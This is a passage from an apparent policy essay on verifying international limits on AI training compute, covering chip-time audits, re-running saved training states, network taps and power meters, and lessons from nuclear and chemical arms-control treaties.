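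A cheat could also spread the run over several months. If 2 per cent of the chip time went unexplained every month, the owner would have enough for a forbidden run after about five months. Inspectors would need to keep a running total of unexplained time, as they would for the chips themselves.

Checking that the owner really used the chip time as declared takes five steps:

1. The owner declares each job, including its program, its data, the number of chips and the times when it started and finished.
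2. While a training job runs, the owner regularly saves its intermediate state, meaning the model's parameters and everything else the program needs to continue. The owner immediately sends inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved state, which reveals nothing about its contents.
3. The inspectors later choose random segments of the job. The owner supplies the saved state at the start of each one, with the program and the data.
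4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the segment and compares its result with the next saved state.
5. The inspectors add up the chip time of all the jobs that passed and subtract it from the total available.

The fingerprints prevent the owner from inventing a history after learning which segments the inspectors have picked. Choosing segments at random lets the inspectors check only a small sample. As with dummy servers, 59 checks are enough for a 95 per cent chance of detection if 5 per cent of the segments are false, however long the job was.

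If a permitted run just below the limit is divided into 10,000 segments of 10²⁰ operations each, a trusted cluster of 100 chips could repeat one segment in about 42 minutes and all 59 in less than two days. Storage is a bigger burden. Each saved state of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill about 600 large hard disks. The owner could save less often, but then each segment would take longer to repeat.

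The same approach can work for a model that answers customers' questions. Inspectors choose answers at random, and the trusted computer checks whether the declared model gives the same reply to the same question. If *n* random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/*n* of the answers are false, or about 1 per cent for 300 checks.

### From Shavit's proposal to outside devices

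Yonadav Shavit combined many of these pieces in 2023, in the paper whose sampling figures appeared earlier. Under that plan, the chips' owner would have to produce a training history that explained every record the chips had saved. The idea built on "proof of learning", a 2021 method for showing that someone had trained a model. Other researchers soon fooled that method with false histories.

Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested a way to catch such histories on small language models. A model briefly does better on text that it has just trained on. If a saved copy of the model shows no such improvement on the text that its owner says it had just trained on, the declared history is probably false. Their tests caught the published attacks on proof of learning, which is encouraging, but a state could spend much more money on developing new attacks than the people who devised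 those.

Shavit's plan also needed chips whose built-in software both sides could trust, and rival states may never agree on such a chip. Much of the later work therefore puts the monitoring in separate devices that can be attached to ordinary chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, takes snapshots of its memory and compares them with the declared job. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

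Baker and colleagues described two other kinds of device in more detail in 2025. A network tap copies the data that chips send one another, so that a secure computer can look for traffic that does not fit the declared job. Inspectors might trust an optical splitter to make the copy, because it is a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre and has no electronics in which to hide anything. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, can be used to estimate how hard the chips are working. If a hall of 10,000 chips draws its full 12.5 megawatts all night while the owner declares it idle, something is wrong. But a meter cannot show which of two equally demanding programs is running.

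Cameras are the simplest device and can verify the narrowest claim, which is that nobody has moved a server or connected a new cable. Inspectors need to know this because a tap on the declared cables misses traffic on any others.

| Method | Claim it tests | Secrets at risk | Readiness in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared jobs and logs | The owner's records are consistent | Customers and schedules | Usable now, but weak alone |
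| Fingerprints of saved states | The owner has not rewritten the history | Very few | Saving states is routine; trusted recording by the chip is not |
| Re-running segments | The declared program and data give the declared result | The model, data and code | Works on small models; needs a cluster both sides trust |
| Network taps | The chips exchange only what the job requires | Anything that passes between chips | Basic taps exist; the analysis is still research |
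| Power meters | The chips do about as much work as declared | Timing and workload | Meters exist; nobody knows how well they would expose a determined cheat |
| Cameras | Nobody moves or rewires the chips | The layout of the hall | Usable now |

Re-running a segment exposes the most valuable secrets, because the trusted computer needs the whole model and so would have to work behind an information barrier. The host's laboratory in the 1967 field test shows why the owner cannot supply this computer alone. The inspectors cannot supply it alone either, because the owner would fear theft. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Each side could put its own machine in the same sealed room and accept a result only if the two machines agree. Both sides would still need to guard the room and check everything that left it.

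Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade both the chip-based methods and the outside devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, and the Biopreparat case is a good reason to treat them as more than a stopgap.

### Honest jobs with different results

An honest calculation on AI chips often gives a different answer when it is re-run, so inspectors cannot assume that the two results will match. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. An AI chip divides its additions among thousands of processing units, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. In training, tiny differences can grow until two honest runs produce visibly different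 models.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured the effect in 2025. They sent one question to a large language model 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and received 80 different answers. The answers differed mainly because the chips ordered their calculations differently depending on how many requests they were handling at once. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, their improved fixed-order program took about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary one.

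Engineers can remove much of the variation between runs of the same calculation, with an overhead that should fall as the programs improve. Making a training run across thousands of chips repeatable is harder, especially if the trusted computer uses a different type of chip. Inspectors could instead accept small differences, but that would give a cheat some room to alter the calculation, and nobody yet knows how much a clever cheat could do with it.

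Owners can also declare more chip time than a genuine job needs. If an owner says that a program ran at 30 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, but an efficient version could have reached 40 per cent, the job needs only three-quarters of the declared time, leaving a quarter for something else. An owner could also blame hardware failures for the extra time, because a crash means repeating all the work since the last saved state. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need better estimates of how efficiently a job could run. Until those exist, inspectors could compare similar jobs at different data centres and question an owner whose programs always seemed slow or prone to crashes.

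### Forbidden work in innocent pieces

An owner could divide a forbidden training run into jobs that are each below the limit. The supercomputer inspectors saw an early version of this problem when buyers learned to build a powerful machine by linking ordinary computers that needed no licence. By 2000 Johnson was asking whether such "distributed" computing had made the official measure of computer speed obsolete.

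Inspectors have a good way to detect a training run split into smaller jobs if the owner declares all of them. Every training job starts from either random numbers or an existing model, so inspectors can require the owner to show which earlier job produced the starting model, then add up the operations along the whole chain. Ten jobs of 2 × 10²³ operations that build on one another amount to a single run of 2 × 10²⁴, twice the limit. The method fails if some of the jobs ran on undeclared chips or belonged to a disguised cloud customer whose other suppliers the inspectors do not know.

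Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips instead. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. A connection of one megabyte per second is more than enough for a group that produces 100,000 words or word fragments a second, which at four bytes each come to 0.4 megabytes. Groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters. One full update for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send over the same connection.

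Working alone, a group of 128 chips would need about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ operations. The limit on connections is meant to stop ten groups from doing it together in about three weeks. A great advantage of the limit is that inspectors do not need to see the owner's programs. But researchers keep finding ways for distant chips to exchange less data. If they could compress an update a hundredfold, sending it would take little more than half an hour, and the limit would barely slow groups that exchanged updates only a few times a day. Inspectors would have to keep tightening the limit, and a data centre that served images or video could not work under one this tight.

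### When the methods change

Any method of recognising forbidden work by its appearance will soon become outdated. Training and answering questions used to place quite different demands on chips, so inspectors had some hope of telling them apart by power use or network traffic. Developers now train many models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and adjusting them according to the results. For much of such a training run, the chips appear to be answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart expect classification by power use to be difficult against a state that wants to cheat, although temporary access to the programs would help, because inspectors could record what each declared job normally looks like.

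Re-running is less vulnerable to new methods because inspectors do not need to recognise them. A trusted computer can repeat an unfamiliar program as easily as a familiar one, provided the owner has declared it and made it repeatable. Inspectors then know exactly which model the program produced, and can test it for dangerous abilities instead of guessing from how it was trained. Such tests are still unreliable, so a model that passes may be more capable than it appears.

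The limits would need regular revision. In 1996 most American computers rated up to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second could be exported without a licence. By December 2003 the limit was 190,000 million, according to BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), a 95-fold increase in less than eight years. Officials kept raising it because ordinary computers kept reaching it. An AI agreement would probably have to lower its limit over time, since developers are learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Lowering a limit is much harder politically than raising one, because each reduction bans work that was previously legal.

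## How much cheating can be tolerated, and what happened when it was caught?

No inspection regime catches every violation, so governments have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Paul Nitze, an American arms control adviser, gave the best-known answer while defending the INF Treaty. He said the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

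Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide missiles. In a December 1987 speech, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), he said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of a guarantee. The United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil. Nitze thought hidden missiles would matter little, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being seen. Belcher's *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988) reports that he told senators a month later that a secret force would also become steadily less reliable.

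Senator Jesse Helms objected that American military intelligence thought the Soviets might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 they declared. Even if that estimate was correct, it would not have shown that verification failed Nitze's test, because 300 untested missiles might not have been a useful force. In 1992 US Secretary of State James Baker added a second requirement, that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

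### A bomb's worth of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors use numbers instead of a general test. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The agency's 2001 glossary derives its detection goals from those estimates:

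| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Even under these goals, a state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish making bomb components about three weeks before the next one. The quantities may also be too large, since Baker notes that critics think a bomb could need between half and an eighth as much material. Still, inspectors can use the numbers to decide how often to visit and how large a loss to look for.

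### The equivalent for chips

Suppose a state hides *N* chips, each with a top speed of *s* operations per second, and keeps them busy a fraction *u* of the time. A training run of *C* operations then takes

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*)

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (*s*) and utilisation (*u*) is 40 per cent, 10,000 chips would take about 289 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips would take about 29. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

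A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but half the chips can train the same model in twice the time if they have enough memory. A significant quantity of chips therefore has to be measured in chip-days, and for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run it is about 2.9 million.

How much cheating a treaty can tolerate depends heavily on where it sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a limit on training. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴ operations, another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷.

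| Size of run | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

To apply Nitze's test, let *D* be the time inspectors need to detect the run and *R* the time governments need to stop it. The largest hidden stock that a treaty can tolerate is

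*N* = *C* / [*s* × *u* × (*D* + *R*)]

A regime that detects and stops a run of 10²⁶ operations within a month could tolerate about 96,000 hidden chips. If detecting and stopping the run takes a year, the limit falls to about 7,900 chips. If it takes ten years, roughly how long Iraq's enrichment programme stayed secret, the limit falls to about 790.

*R* belongs in the formula because stopping a cheat after the run has finished may achieve little. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard disk, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors could therefore destroy a secret data centre without knowing whether the model had survived, whereas in Iraq they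 could crush the missiles and count the wreckage.

Nitze's other reassurance also applies poorly to compute. A state can test a secret model indoors, and hidden chips wear out slowly. At the failure rate Avellar cites, about 98 per cent would still work after five years. They would not quickly become obsolete either. IFP, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, such as the H100, even though Nvidia had a newer generation by then.

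Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what inspectors could find can be compared with the tolerable stock. They think that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Their main evidence is a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide, in which a program looked for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above ten megawatts and missed four smaller ones. If a state does try to hide a site, they say, inspectors could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

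A state might be able to generate the electricity for such a site covertly. Scher and Thiergart observe that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. A well-hidden site could therefore do a significant amount of computation in a month, relative to a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors would have no good reason to expect to find it in time.

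### A shrinking allowance

How fast the tolerable stock shrinks depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, while Barnett gives a range of three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at a median of about ten from a small set of models, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". The table shows how many hidden chips a cheat would need to match today's 10²⁶ model in 289 days:

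| Yearly fall in computing needed | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 3 times | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 60 times | 10,000 | 170 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the danger from small stocks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. A cheat with a few hundred chips would gain less from such changes than a company with 100,000.

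A cheat can gain by waiting, even if efficiency improves slowly. With 1,000 chips, matching today's 10²⁶ model would take nearly eight years at present efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a cheat who leaves the chips switched off for two years would then need only about 320 days. The model would be ready in under three years, and the site would draw power for less than one of them. A treaty that restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would slow these efficiency gains, provided it could stop researchers from secretly sharing improvements.

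By then, the model could still be the most capable in the world if other countries had stopped at the treaty's limit. If they had kept building more capable models, it might give the cheat no lead, though a model that can help design a biological weapon remains dangerous after better ones appear.

Faster chips also reduce the number of chips that a given tolerance allows. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* puts one of Google's TPUv7 chips at about 2.3 H100s, so about 4,350 of them would match 10,000 H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so 10,000 H100-equivalents is about half a day's shipments. A treaty should state its tolerance in computing power, because a fixed number of chips would allow more computing power every year.

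### Missiles in other people's countries

These calculations assume that governments act once they know about a violation. In past regimes, inspectors sometimes failed to detect cheating, but governments also failed to prove what they had detected, or proved it and then did not act effectively. Better sensors help mainly with detection.

The INF Treaty provides an example of each, starting with a failure to detect. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed all 1,846 missiles it had declared under the treaty, including 239 SS-23s. But it had not declared another 72 SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced it was getting rid of its share. The Soviet Union said it had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect, so they were no longer its own. The United States concluded that the Soviets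 had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably" violated the treaty.

American negotiators were partly to blame. Hafemeister says they had not asked about missiles shared with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's own Pershing missiles. A state preparing for a chip treaty could similarly move servers to a friendly country before the first declaration, so negotiators would need to ask about chips abroad even if the question embarrassed their allies.

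Hafemeister judges that the six other Soviet violations on an official American list were militarily insignificant and mostly due to sloppiness. In the largest group, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty required missiles and launchers to travel separately. The two governments discussed this in a joint commission, and the Soviets changed their practice. A chip registry would produce many errors of this kind, and a treaty that treated each one as cheating would not last long.

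### A false accusation

Governments can also accuse an innocent party. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the limit. It had estimated the tests' yields from the strength of seismic waves measured far away.

American analysts overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests because they had not corrected enough for differences in the rock that seismic waves passed through. An explosion at the Soviet site in Semipalatinsk produced stronger distant signals than an equal one in Nevada. Small errors matter because seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale. If yield rises tenfold for every 0.75 units of magnitude, a reading that is 0.3 too high makes an explosion look 2.5 times as large as it was. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on the issue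 in 1987, recalls that six agencies split three to three over the charge of Soviet cheating and that President Reagan sided with the accusers.

The two countries settled the question by measuring nuclear tests together. In 1988 American experts placed a cable in the ground near a Soviet nuclear device and timed how fast the explosion crushed the cable, and Soviet experts monitored a test in Nevada. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

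Inspectors who estimate computing from power use could make the same kind of mistake. If they assume that chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed when the true figure was 20, an honest owner will appear to have done twice as much training as it did. Joint measurements at each side's data centres before any accusation would reduce that risk.

### The 9M729

In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it. American officials could not use routine inspections to investigate, because the treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed their declared missiles, as The Foreign Service Journal (2020) explains. Even if the inspections had continued, they might not have found a new missile, because they covered declared sites.

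For years the United States revealed little of its evidence, and it did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. A year later Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, alleged that Russia had disguised the tests. He said Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types of missile, and then fired it over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal on its own, much as a forbidden training run can look legal when its owner splits it into small jobs.

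In The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*, former American ambassador Steven Pifer proposed that Russia let American experts examine the 9M729 missile, since the size of its fuel tanks would indicate its range. Russia had complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could hold banned cruise missiles, and Pifer suggested opening some of those to inspection too. In January 2019 Russia displayed a 9M729 canister and launcher to foreign officers and journalists. The United States stayed away, arguing that a static display could not establish the missile's range, and left the INF Treaty that August.

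Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017, about three years after the accusation, so the United States detected the violation early enough to respond. But Nitze's test also required denying the violator the benefit of cheating, and the United States never did that. The available responses were poor. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* listed new American missiles and withdrawal from arms control treaties among the options, but reported analysts' concern that withdrawal would remove all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces.

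The conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* warned before the signing that a treaty without penalties would give Moscow no incentive to comply. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles, so the warning was too strong, but it describes the later dispute rather well. *The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts more weight on the treaty's rigidity and recommends more flexible ways to review terms and settle disputes.

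Just over five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal. In that time, 10,000 hidden chips could complete six consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

### The inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, appears to offer a remedy for such stalemates, but no state has ever used it. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

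A government that demands an inspection takes a risk even when its suspicion is correct. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused state can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. A cheater could empty a small server room in a fraction of that time. If the inspectors then find nothing, the result embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent.

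Allies can also protect a suspect, though a public finding can partly get around this. Syria had Russia's support, but in 2020 the treaty's investigators concluded, without a challenge inspection, that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a fairly mild penalty that came four years after the attacks.

### Iraq, 1998

Inspectors in Iraq could easily detect and prove that the government was obstructing them. Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and ended it almost entirely in October. It relented in November under threat of attack, but on 15 December UNSCOM's chairman reported that it was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq did not let inspectors return until November 2002.

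All five permanent members of the UN Security Council had voted for the inspections in 1991. By 1998 Russia, China and France wanted to ease the pressure on Iraq, so the council could not agree on a penalty. Iraq's complaints about spying also became more credible in early 1999, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

The bombing punished Iraq for its obstruction but did not restore access, and for nearly four years foreign governments had to guess what Iraq was doing. The United States and Britain wrongly concluded that it had stockpiles of banned weapons, and investigators found none after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had committed a real violation by obstructing inspections, but the obstruction was misleading evidence of what it still possessed.

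Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development will also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. The Security Council's division is a reason to doubt this, because states that agree on a danger can still disagree about a particular suspect seven years later. A treaty could leave less room for disagreement by fixing some penalties in advance, such as an immediate halt to chip deliveries when a state refuses an inspection.

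### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

Baker's 2023 review is the most encouraging account of what nuclear verification implies for AI. It covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened IAEA system for non-proliferation, or of the strongest widely used systems for verifying arsenal limits and test bans. Seven states have sought nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired them while still a member. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

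The encouragement depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments should also start with a limited system that they can strengthen quickly, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker admits that the Additional Protocol is almost untested against secret weapons programmes, and that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

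The 72 SS-23s fit poorly with Baker's tally, which counts the INF Treaty among the successes. They were perhaps too few and too short in range to be a "major" failure, but the system missed nearly a quarter of all the known missiles of that type. The 9M729 fits the tally better, because the United States detected it, but it also shows the limits of a record that covers only detection, since a treaty can collapse even with a perfect detection record.

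Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, accepts the nuclear record as a source of methods but calls the analogy to AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties worked because both sides accepted rough equality and knew that neither could escape the other's weapons. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley also describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, the remaining uncertainty lets treaty opponents demand stronger proof, and stronger proof requires the access that the state feared.

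Daley opens with the failed attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Iraq's experience with UNSCOM supports the warning about espionage. The test-ban dispute is evidence against it, since the joint measurements of 1988 gave each side more access and ended the argument. Negotiators can therefore sometimes avoid the danger of the circle, and Daley recommends joint testing for that reason. The INF Treaty shows that equality is not always necessary, because the Soviets gave up 3,154 warheads and the Americans 856. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, though, so neither gave up its basic security.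 Daley's doubt about the leader's motives remains the most serious objection to the analogy, and better inspection methods do not answer it.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari focus their proposal on governments' reluctance to accuse each other. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in about 47 per cent. They recommend a new international organisation that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in those data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

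Automatic triggers would help most where the Chemical Weapons Convention has been weakest, but they would also produce false alarms. The IAEA usually limits the chance of a false alarm in its material accounts to 5 per cent per test. If a chip agency tested 1,000 honest data centres every month at that rate, it would trigger about 600 needless inspections a year. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 12, but the tests would miss more real violations. Some needless inspections might be useful, since inspections carry less stigma when honest owners receive them too.

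The agency would also need governments to agree on what counts as an anomaly, which would revive the argument over three inspections or seven. A trigger can start an inspection, but it can't guarantee that inspectors will get in. In 1998, UNSCOM's inspectors were already in Iraq and had the legal right to enter any site they chose, but they could not do their work.
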